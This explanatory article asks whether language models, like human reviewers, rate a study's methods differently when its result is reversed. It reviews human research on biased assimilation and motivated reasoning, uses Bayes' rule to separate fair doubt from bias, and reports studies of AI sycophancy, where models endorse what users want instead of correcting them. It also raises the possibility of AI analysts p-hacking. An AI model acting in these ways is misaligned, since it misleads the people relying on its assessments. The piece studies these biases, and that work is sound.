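# Do language models judge a study's methods differently when its conclusion is reversed?

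## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. Researchers now use them to summarise studies, review papers before publication and run statistical analyses, all of which involve judging the quality of research. Psychologists have long reported that people find more fault with a study when they dislike its conclusion. Researchers can test fairly directly whether language models do the same.

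In an invented study, a psychologist tosses a coin for each of 240 students to decide whether they read a textbook chapter on paper or on a screen. The students are due to take a twenty-question test the next day, but 31 of them, split about evenly between the two groups, don't turn up. In one version of the write-up, the paper group averages 14.1 correct answers and the screen group 12.9. In the other version, the two averages are swapped and everything else is the same.

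In a swap test, the tester takes two versions of a study with the same methods but different results (or different topic labels), asks a fresh copy of the same language model to assess each one, and compares the judgements. Suppose the copy that reads "paper wins" praises the coin toss and doesn't mention the absentees, while the copy that reads "screens win" objects that 13% of the students were missing. A sensible person could defend either view of the absentees, but it's much harder to defend picking the view after seeing which format won.

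### What may change between the versions

"What do you make of this study?" runs several questions together, and the right answers to them behave differently when the result flips.

The coin toss, the number of students and the test are the same in both versions, so a model that gives the methods seven out of ten in one version should give them seven in the other. A narrow exception is that a very surprising result can be a fair reason to suspect a fault that the write-up doesn't mention.

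The judgment of whether the result is true, however, may well change when the conclusion is reversed. It depends on both the study and the prior, which is the probability a person or model assigns to a claim before seeing the study. A reader who already thought that paper beats screens should be more confident after reading the first version and less confident after reading the second, though they may still lean towards paper. So a model that responds to the second version with "I doubt this" hasn't shown any bias yet, but it has if it gives the reason that 240 students are too few and accepted the same number when paper won.

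Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, makes a similar distinction among failed experiments. Some fail because the researchers used the wrong statistical test or too few subjects. Others are sound experiments that return a negative answer, such as a large, careful clinical trial of a drug that turns out not to work. Lee also has a third category, for experiments where nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the execution was poor. A judge's preferences can presumably influence its assessment most in these ambiguous cases.

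Readers, reviewers and analysts also have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient to stop looking for further studies, asking for extra experiments or running analyses. The right stopping point depends on the stakes and on how much doubt remains, so it can differ between the versions for good reasons. A school about to throw out its printed textbooks, for example, should want more evidence than a curious student. But the stopping point shouldn't depend on whether the answer was welcome. Someone who rechecks the data whenever screens win, and never when paper wins, will catch the errors that favour screens and miss the errors that favour paper, even if every check is honest. Statisticians call it optional stopping when someone decides whether to collect more data or run more analyses after seeing the results so far. With enough attempts, chance alone will tend to produce the answer that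 person hoped for.

### The model's prior and the user's wish

A result is congenial when it agrees with a belief or wish and uncongenial when it contradicts one, so it matters whose belief or wish is meant. A human scientist usually has both the belief and the wish. When a language model judges a study, the prior belief is the model's and the wish is the user's.

Suppose the model's prior favours paper and the user sells digital textbooks. "Screens win" is then congenial to the user but not to the model's prior. If the model objects to the absentees in that version, its prior is the likelier cause; if it objects to them when paper wins, the user's wish is. The two biases could also cancel out, so a tester who tried only this combination would see even grading from a model that has both.

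The prior comes mostly from pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. The model receives passages from websites, books and papers and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. Claims that people write down often and confidently become likely continuations, and the finished model answers questions as if it held those views. For testing, it's enough that a researcher can ask the model how probable a claim is before showing it the study, whether or not the prior counts as belief.

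Researchers publish a skewed sample of what they find. Lee cites a count of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers in a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee argues that models trained on this literature inherit an expectation that experiments succeed. If that's right, "no effect" would be a somewhat uncongenial result for nearly any model on nearly any topic. Lee proposes testing this on records of completed clinical trials but hasn't done so.

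There is firmer evidence that associations from training can change a model's grades while the manuscript stays the same. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten research papers under invented author names and varied the university. Papers from less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. When the team had a model invent CVs for the same authors, the CVs also differed sharply by university, which is part of why they attribute the effect to priors in the training data. They changed details about the author but not the result, so their study is related to the present question but doesn't answer it.

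The pull towards the user comes from later training, when developers train the pretrained model to be a helpful assistant. People, or another model acting as judge, compare possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the judges tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the model learns to agree. This tendency to shift answers towards what the user believes or wants is called sycophancy.

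It is unclear how much of this comes from human raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Telling the textbook seller that screens won, when they did, is accurate and so doesn't count. They examined three collections of human comparisons. In one, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; in another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Automated judges also seem able to add to the problem. Training a small model on grading rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, compared with rubrics that played those values down. The largest effect they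 measured in use came from putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

That last finding is useful to experimenters because they can add or remove information about the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes one way to do this. The same model discusses a topic with a user who agrees with a claim, a user who disagrees and a user who is neutral. Any side the model takes with the neutral user counts as its own position, and sycophancy is how often its verdict matches the views of the other two users. A model's own position can be quite stable when it has nobody to please. In the debate experiments of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models very rarely argued against their measured priors unless the experimenters had given the judge a particular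 persona, which is a role or set of beliefs written into its instructions. The paper describes its method of measuring priors as relatively weak.

### Readers, reviewers and analysts

Models meet research in three roles, and a double standard does different damage in each.

A model acts as a reader of evidence when it receives one or more studies and tells the user what they show overall. This is probably the most common role. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers, nearly half of whom said they frequently use AI for gathering information and for editing. A biased reader would give the user a lopsided summary but would not change the studies themselves.

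A peer reviewer criticises a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Some venues openly use language models for this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. Elsewhere, reviewers use models on their own initiative. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers for ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, and 50.5% said they had used a language model. Among reviewers forbidden to use one at all, 22.5% said they had done so anyway, not counting those the organisers had already caught and excluded from the survey.

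Many of these reviews are good, but a good review can still apply a double standard. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms for whether each was correct, significant and well supported. This is a careful way to grade a review, but each paper has only one result, so it can't show whether a reviewer would make the same criticism if the result were reversed. For example, "You lost 31 students" is a correct criticism of both versions of the reading study, so a biased reviewer who raised it only when the result favored screens would still get full credit for it.

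As a data analyst, a model gets a dataset and a question and produces the result itself. It often works as an agent, which means it uses tools over many steps, for example to write and run code. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, of whom 81% had tried AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week (39% among economists). The respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Anthropic's product, so use among all social scientists in early 2026 was probably lower. Bias in this role is the hardest to spot from outside, because readers of the finished paper never see the analyses that the model dropped.

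### Four statistical terms

Most complaints about methods involve a few ideas, and the ICML study illustrates three of them. Besides the survey, Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an experiment in which the conference randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them.

Sample size is the number of observations. To see how many reviews were human-written, the team ran some of them through a detector of AI text. In a sample of 100 reviews by people who would have accepted either policy and got the permissive one, the detector classed 37% as human-written, give or take 9 percentage points. In a sample of 500 from a similar group, the figure was 35%, give or take 4. The second sample was five times larger, but its margin of error was only slightly less than half as wide, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample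 size. Whether a sample is too small therefore depends on the size of the difference to be detected. A hundred reviews are plenty to distinguish 37% from 60% but too few to distinguish it from 42%, whichever direction the difference runs.

Statistical significance concerns how easily chance could have produced a result. On papers that had reviewers from both groups, the reviewers with permission wrote 199 characters more on average, with a p-value of 0.01. This means that if the policy made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about once in a hundred such experiments. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but a significant effect isn't necessarily large. Reviews at the conference were roughly 3,500 characters long, and the team calls the effect very small. A biased judge can therefore cite the p-value to support a welcome result,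 or the effect size to dismiss an unwelcome one.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both of the things a study compares. In Anthropic's survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The agents may have helped, but the survey can't rule out that people who were already productive took up the new tools first. Random assignment deals with this problem, which is why the psychologist in the reading study tossed a coin. Otherwise, the keener students might all have picked paper. A critic can nearly always think of a possible confounder in a study without random assignment, so a swap test should check whether the model raises one equally often for both results.

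Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible analytical choices that a question and a dataset leave open. A specification is one complete set of these choices: the sample, variables, controls and statistical model. In one experiment, the senior academics who oversee reviewing at ICML rated the quality of reviews on a scale that the team standardised to run from −2.5 to 2.5. Papers under the policy that let reviewers use a language model got reviews rated 0.08 higher, a significant difference. Adjusting for review length halved the difference to 0.04. When the team instead compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers from the two groups, the difference was −0.007, indistinguishable from zero. An analyst could use this experiment to defend either the conclusion that permission to use a language model slightly improved the reviews or the conclusion that it did not.

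Kim, Deng and colleagues reported all three numbers. P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the wanted statistical result. A coding agent can run dozens of analyses in an afternoon.

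## How people judge studies whose results they dislike

Psychologists have run swap tests on people since the 1970s, and most of the designs that researchers now use on language models come from those tests. Some findings have held up for more than forty years, but a few of the most quoted have not. Most participants held a belief and presumably wanted it to be true, so "congenial" here means fitting both the belief and the wish unless the text says otherwise.

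### Reviewers who got the same methods with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal. Behaviourists favoured changing behaviour with rewards, such as prizes for schoolwork. Their critics argued that rewards can backfire, because a child given prizes for doing puzzles may lose interest in them once the prizes stop. Mahoney wrote up a fictitious experiment in which preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles, and researchers later recorded how much the children still played with the puzzles.

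Seventy-five reviewers each received one of five versions at random, and 67 sent back a review. In the congenial version, the rewarded children stayed interested. For the uncongenial version, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves on the graph, so that rewards seemed to have undermined the children's interest. Another version stopped after the methods section. The remaining two had ambiguous results, and their discussion sections argued for opposite sides.

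On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the result was congenial and 2.4 when it was uncongenial. Those who saw no results gave an average of 3.4. The typical recommendation was acceptance with moderate revisions for the congenial version, and between major revision and rejection for the uncongenial one. Ratings of the topic's relevance were similar (5.2 and 4.9), so reviewers of the uncongenial version weren't marking everything down. A reviewer of the congenial version wrote, "I find little to criticize," while a reviewer of the uncongenial version wrote that there were "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

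The most interesting result came from a typing error. The methods section described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results table then showed twelve children. Only 25% of the reviewers who saw the congenial result pointed this out, against 71.4% of those who saw the uncongenial one. Unlike a rating of 2.4, which is a matter of opinion, this was a factual error that didn't depend on the study's results.

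However, those percentages represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14, and groups that small give only very rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in methods ratings ran from 0.34 to 3.78 points, or from trivial to very large. Among reviewers given ambiguous results, the pattern for the typing error was reversed, with 54% catching it when the discussion was congenial and 29% when it wasn't. Reviewers who read the same version also barely agreed about the methods. Their agreement was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect, although they had predicted 0.69.

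Emerson and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale in medicine. The European Association of Science Editors' notice *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each assessed one of two versions of a clinical trial. One version reported a difference between treatments and the other reported none. This time the researchers had planted errors on purpose. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods section 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive one, although the two sections were identical, and they were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication.

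Emerson's planned and much larger experiment replicated Mahoney's accidental finding, but the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. Emerson's reviewers had no known stake in the treatment. They may have found a null result dull, or suspected that a trial with no effect had been badly run. Either reaction would be closer to the expectation of success that Lee attributes to the published literature than to dislike of a particular conclusion.

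It is less clear how much this affects what journals publish. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real medical manuscripts and found that those with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). The researchers reported no statistically significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a fairly large bias. A later field experiment used dummy submissions and was preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plan in advance. *Discover* magazine noted that the few earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects. The direction of the reviewers' bias is therefore better established than its size.

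### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment in this field, Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979 gave students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original procedure and repeat it. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against.

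One of the invented studies compared murder rates in states with and without the death penalty. The other compared rates within states before and after they adopted it. Every student read one study that found deterrence and one that found none. For half the students, the comparison between states found deterrence, and for the other half, the before-and-after comparison did. A general preference for one method therefore couldn't explain the ratings.

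Students saw each result first, then the study's details, criticisms of its method and a reply. They rated how well the researchers had conducted each study from −8 to 8. The table shows the average ratings and those from Guess and Coppock's replication, which recruited people online in 2014.

| Raters | Study that found deterrence | Study that found no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
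| 24 opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 50 supporters, replication | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| 68 opponents, replication | −0.56 | 2.25 |

The replication participants were more generous overall, but the gaps between the columns are similar, at 3.1 and 3.24 points among supporters and 1.8 and 2.81 among opponents. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes written comments in which the students justified their ratings. One supporter of the death penalty praised the comparison between states for its "carefully selected group of states" when it found deterrence. Another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when the same design found no deterrence.

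Psychologists call this effect biased assimilation, and it is among the better replicated findings in this area. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect when people judged essays on two controversial issues. However, MacCoun concludes in a review that the effect appears reliably in people with extreme attitudes but is difficult to reproduce in people with moderate ones. Lord and colleagues selected participants with firm views, so the effect they found is probably larger than it would be in average students.

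The experiment became famous for a second claim, which has held up much less well. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it on average, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence moves people's views further apart, which they called attitude polarization.

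One problem with the death penalty study is that the students estimated their own change of mind. Guess and Coppock also found polarization when they asked people for that estimate, but they report that no replication of the study had found it by comparing attitudes measured before and after. On another topic, MacCoun mentions that McHoskey did find polarization with the direct measure, after giving people evidence about the Kennedy assassination. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that true polarization happens but is infrequent.

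A second problem is that everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so it had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many reports for and against deterrence each person read. Each report that found deterrence raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and each report that found none lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.44. Both groups moved towards the evidence, even when it probably went against their politics. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, also describe polarization as rare in recent studies of hot-button issues and viral misinformation, but they note that these findings don't settle what happens when arguments target people's deepest convictions.

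The two findings are compatible, because a person can rate a study's methods unfairly low when they dislike its result and still be somewhat persuaded by it. A low rating therefore doesn't show that the reader ignored the result.

### Scientists, and beliefs made to order

Koehler (1993) found the double standard in people trained in research too. In the first of two experiments, he gave science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies more favourably when the results agreed with the belief he had given them, and the effect was larger for strong beliefs. Because the issues were fictitious, the students had no longstanding attachment to either side. The experiment therefore comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a prior belief, although the students may have quickly become attached to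 their new beliefs.

*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) summarises Koehler's second experiment, which tested people with a real stake in the subject. Koehler posted materials to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each respondent evaluated a made-up telepathy experiment in which a "sender" tries to transmit an image to a "receiver" in another room. Koehler varied whether the experiment succeeded and how good its methods were: how the researchers randomised the images, how they separated the two people and whether the judges knew the right answer.

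Both parapsychologists and sceptics gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their views. MacCoun repeats the finding that the sceptics showed the larger bias, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p below 0.10), so it is weak evidence. The written comments showed a less clear pattern than the ratings. Most were negative whatever the quality of the study. Parapsychologists criticised the good and bad versions about equally, while sceptics were less critical of the good one. Ersby suggests that sceptics who had given a sound experiment a low mark may have struggled to justify the mark in detail.

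Someone who is nearly certain that telepathy is impossible may be reasonable in suspecting a hidden fault in a study that supports it. Koehler's ratings can't fully separate that suspicion from bias.

In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated its methods more highly. There is also a little more evidence that expertise doesn't reduce this bias. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) found that prior beliefs swayed psychological scientists' evaluations more than undergraduates'. This finding comes from a conference poster, though, and the scientists were better at spotting weak experimental results.

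### How a wish gets into the reasoning

Motivated reasoning means searching for, using or judging evidence in a way that favours a preferred conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, rules and strategies a person uses.

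When the seller of digital textbooks learns that paper won in the reading study, the seller searches memory for a reason to doubt the result and recalls that missing participants can distort an experiment. If screens had won, the seller might have recalled that random assignment takes care of most confounding. Both rules are sound, and the seller applies each one honestly. The bias is in which rule the seller recalls, and that is hard for the seller to notice. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

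The same account explains what limits the bias. People want a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can construct such a justification. If the seller can find nothing wrong with the study, he or she will probably accept its finding that paper won. MacCoun cites an experiment by Sherman and Kunda in which caffeine drinkers' understanding of research methods limited how far they could dismiss findings about the dangers of caffeine. Wishes should therefore influence conclusions most when the evidence is ambiguous. MacCoun reports several studies that fit this prediction, in which jurors were swayed more by things other than the evidence when the evidence was evenly balanced.

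People often reason better when they want to be accurate. In the experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. But this worked only if they expected it before they saw the information, apparently because the bias arises while people take the evidence in. Trying harder also doesn't help people who don't know a better way to reason. In one case, people who expected to explain themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details.

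Ditto and Lopez (1992) showed that what people want to be true can influence when they stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the experiment, in which the researchers told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some had been told that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who had been told that a change meant they were healthy waited longer before accepting the result, and MacCoun adds that they were more than twice as likely to test themselves again.

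Retesting after a frightening result is sensible, and a doctor would do it too, because a mistake could have serious consequences. As evidence against this innocent explanation, Ditto and Lopez report that people with the bad result also rated the deficiency as less serious and more common than the others did. A positive test might be weak evidence that a condition is common, but it isn't evidence that the condition is mild, so the lower seriousness ratings look like wishful thinking.

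Other experiments support the idea that people mostly apply extra scrutiny to arguments they dislike. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more refutations of them and then judged them weaker. According to MacCoun, the effect was larger in people with strong emotional convictions about the issue.

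Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people must want a particular result for this bias to occur. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that prior beliefs alone could produce nearly every result that others had attributed to motivation. Lord, who worked on the death penalty experiment, favored the explanation based on beliefs. In a 1984 follow-up, he and his colleagues found that the effect remained when they told people to be unbiased, but disappeared when they asked people to consider how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite result. MacCoun doubts that this settles the question, because the mental exercise might also weaken the influence of a wish.

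It is still unclear whether people judge unwelcome studies more harshly because they are motivated to reject them or because the results conflict with their prior beliefs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list the difficulty of distinguishing motivated reasoning from other processes as one of three basic gaps in the field. They suspect that the bias depends mostly on how central an attitude is to a person's identity, but they also cite evidence of it in abstract learning tasks where identity plays little part. Which explanation is right affects how much of the human evidence should carry over to language models, because if priors alone can cause the bias, a model could show it without any motivation.

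### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

Kunda's account suggests that if people need a justification for the conclusion they want, those with more skill might be better at finding one. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with a small table of numbers.

In the neutral version, the table reports a trial of a skin cream for rashes:

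| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants say which conclusion the data support. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't use it, so the cream seems to have done harm. Only people who compare these proportions get the right answer. Two obvious shortcuts suggest that the cream works, because far more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better.

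In the political version, the same numbers describe whether crime rose or fell in cities that did or did not ban carrying concealed handguns. The researchers could make the correct answer favour either side by swapping the column labels.

As expected, people who scored well on a numeracy test did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, numeracy helped much more when people liked the correct answer. The most numerate participants therefore showed the widest gap in performance between problems whose answers they liked and those whose answers they didn't. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people accepted the misleading first impression if they liked it and did the arithmetic only if they didn't.

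Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, tested the claim on 1,202 people recruited online. Each person answered six problems: two whose correct answers suited liberals, two that suited conservatives and two with no political content. The topics included guns, climate change and welfare, and the researchers also varied how hard the arithmetic was. Participants again did better when the correct answer agreed with their politics, but this advantage was no greater among numerate people and didn't depend on the difficulty of the problem. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer agreed with their politics.

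This is limited evidence against the original study, because one of the shortcuts always gave the right answer in Baker and colleagues' problems, an oversight they acknowledge. In their difficult skin cream table, 25 users got better and 7 got worse, while 32 non-users got better and 18 got worse. Someone who looks only at the top row, which shows the users, concludes correctly that the cream works (78% of users got better, against 64% of non-users). Kahan and colleagues' explanation requires a tempting wrong answer, and many of Baker's problems didn't have one. Baker and colleagues also cite a large online replication by Kahan's group that agreed with the original.

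Still, the stronger claim now looks doubtful as a general rule. Baker and colleagues point to other research in which people with greater cognitive ability favoured their own beliefs neither more nor less than others did. Congeniality itself affected accuracy in both of Baker and colleagues' experiments, and at every skill level they examined.

Some of that plain effect may arise because people misunderstand the question. When asked what a table shows about gun laws, they may answer with what they believe is true given everything they know. If so, they may still be reading the numbers fairly.

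### Political partisans and offended readers

The largest body of evidence concerns politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated otherwise identical information as more valid and compelling when it supported their political side. The meta-analysis also found that liberals and conservatives did this to about the same degree. Ditto (2019) defends that finding in a reply to the critics Baron and Jost, but accepts that it doesn't settle which side reasons better overall. The evidence that the bias exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is equal on both sides. Baron and Jost also object to calling it a bias, because prior beliefs can make some of the difference in ratings rational.

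In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues examined what people object to in a study, which a rating doesn't show. They ran five experiments with 7,040 participants, who read research abstracts that were identical except for the conclusion. One abstract described a survey of 1,278 people. In one version, liberals were much less willing than conservatives to accept evidence against their politics, and in the other, the reverse was true.

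Participants who were offended by the findings were more likely to say that the writing was unclear, that data couldn't answer such a question and that the sample was too small. They were also more likely to endorse conflicting complaints: that the findings were both preposterous and old news, and that the sample was too small yet personal anecdotes were more informative than data. Someone with a real objection to the sample size would be unlikely to prefer anecdotes, so the combination suggests that people were raising any objection they could find.

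The first experiment, with 397 participants, gave mixed results. Offence correlated strongly with the view that research can't answer the question (between 0.63 and 0.70 for the three abstracts). It correlated only weakly with finding the abstract confusing for two of them, and slightly negatively for the third. Because correlations can't show that offence caused the complaints, Clark and colleagues also swapped the conclusions at random. For an abstract about whether men or women make better mentors, reversing the result clearly changed how offended people were, but its effects on the other judgements were too small to meet the researchers' own threshold for interpreting them. The work is recent, and other groups will need to repeat it before the list of complaints counts as established.

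### Analysts with opposing views on immigration

All of these participants judged other people's results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, examined what happens when researchers with a preference do the analysis themselves. They used data from a project whose organisers gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same dataset and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tighter or looser.

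The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find a more negative one. Borjas and Breznau trace the gap to differences in the teams' specifications. This could happen without anyone cheating, because with so many defensible options, a team could settle on an analysis that seemed right without noticing that it would have looked for another if the result had been unwelcome. Participants also scored one another's research designs, and the teams with the strongest views in either direction got lower scores.

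How much ideology matters here is disputed. In an earlier analysis of the same project, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (2022), Breznau and many of the participants reported that the researchers' prior beliefs and expertise explained very little of the variation in results. Both findings can be true, because the camps can differ on average even if most of the variation comes from choices unrelated to ideology. The researchers' opinions also weren't randomly assigned. People who favour immigration may differ from those who oppose it in their training or usual methods, and those differences could explain part of the gap.

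## When a surprising result is a fair reason to doubt a study

Koehler's sceptics may have been reasonable to suspect a hidden fault in the telepathy experiment. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the everyday example of a friend who reports seeing a polar bear in Berkeley, California. Most people would believe the same friend about a coyote, but would attribute the polar bear sighting to a mistake, a lie or a hallucination. The post recommends discounting the report heavily while becoming slightly less sure that Berkeley has no polar bears. Probability theory can quantify this kind of doubt and show when it stops being fair.

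### From the result to the study's quality

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after seeing evidence. Applied to the quality of a study, it is:

P(sound | result) = P(result | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(result)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(result) is the overall probability of that result, counting sound and unsound studies together.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that students learn more from paper than from screens, and thinks a new study of the question has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time.

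A sound study can favour paper because paper really is better and the study is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or because paper isn't better and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Together that makes 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for a sound study that favours screens. An unsound study favours each side half the time. So:

- If paper wins, P(sound) = (0.82 × 0.7) ÷ (0.82 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.574 ÷ 0.724, or about 0.79.
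- If screens win, P(sound) = (0.18 × 0.7) ÷ (0.18 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.126 ÷ 0.276, or about 0.46.

The reader's trust in the study starts at 0.70. It rises a little if paper wins and falls a good deal if screens win, though the reader dislikes neither result. On the same numbers, the reader's confidence that paper is better should rise from 90% to 97% if paper wins and fall to 72% if screens win. A reader who completely dismisses the study in which screens win has therefore gone too far.

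How much doubt is fair depends on how strong the prior is:

| Prior that paper is better | Study is sound, if paper wins | Study is sound, if screens win | Paper is better, if screens win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 22% |
| 60% | 73% | 66% | 30% |
| 90% | 79% | 46% | 72% |
| 99% | 81% | 34% | 97% |

A reader with no prior opinion learns nothing about a study's quality from its result, and a reader who mildly favours paper can justify only a small difference in trust between a study that supports that view and one that contradicts it. If a language model gives a claim a 60% probability and then rates a study that contradicts it far lower than one that supports it, its prior belief doesn't justify the gap.

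The example also assumes that unsound studies fail at random, which isn't always true. Suppose the seller of digital textbooks paid for the study, and an unsound study from that seller would favour screens 95% of the time. If the study favours paper, a reader who is 90% sure that *screens* are better should become more confident that the study is sound (89%, up from 70%), even though the result is surprising, because an unsound study would rarely have produced it.

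These calculations use only probabilities. The seller's hope that screens win isn't evidence about how students learn, so a user's wishes, unlike a surprising result, don't excuse a model for judging the methods more harshly. If the user has real expertise, their stated belief may be some evidence about the claim, but then the model should adjust its prior openly.

### Hidden faults and visible ones

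A reader surprised by a result may fairly doubt anything the write-up doesn't show. An assistant may have let some students pick their format, or someone may have mixed up two columns in a spreadsheet. With a 54% chance that something is wrong, it makes sense to ask for the raw data.

Now suppose that both versions report a sample of 400 students. The reader already knows the sample size, so the result provides no further evidence about it. Reversing the result also doesn't change how many students the study needs. A reader who finds 400 adequate when paper does better but too small when screens do better may have good reason to suspect a hidden fault, but is wrongly blaming the sample size, which is the same in both versions. An honest reviewer would write that the sample is adequate but that the result is surprising enough to suggest an error somewhere.

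Overall ratings mix the two kinds of judgement, so fair doubt about a surprising result could explain some of the gap between Mahoney's reviewers' ratings, though nobody measured how much.

It is less obvious whether a fair reader may *search* harder for faults when the result is unwelcome. Edwards and Smith argue that this can be rational, because looking for a fallacy takes effort and is worth doing only when there is a decent chance of finding one. An argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. They compare the reader to a psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect. The psychologist will probably spend days finding out what went wrong, but would have moved on to the next study if the effect had appeared.

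Edwards and Smith don't think this excuses everything their participants did. The defence works only if people reached their prior beliefs by good reasoning, which Edwards and Smith doubt is common for topics such as abortion. Their participants also tended to repeat the same counterargument in different words, which doesn't make it stronger. The defence also assumes that checking a study takes a lot of effort. A language model can usually run the same checks on both versions of a study with little effort, so the defence is weaker for a model than for a tired reviewer.

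### When the result does matter to the method

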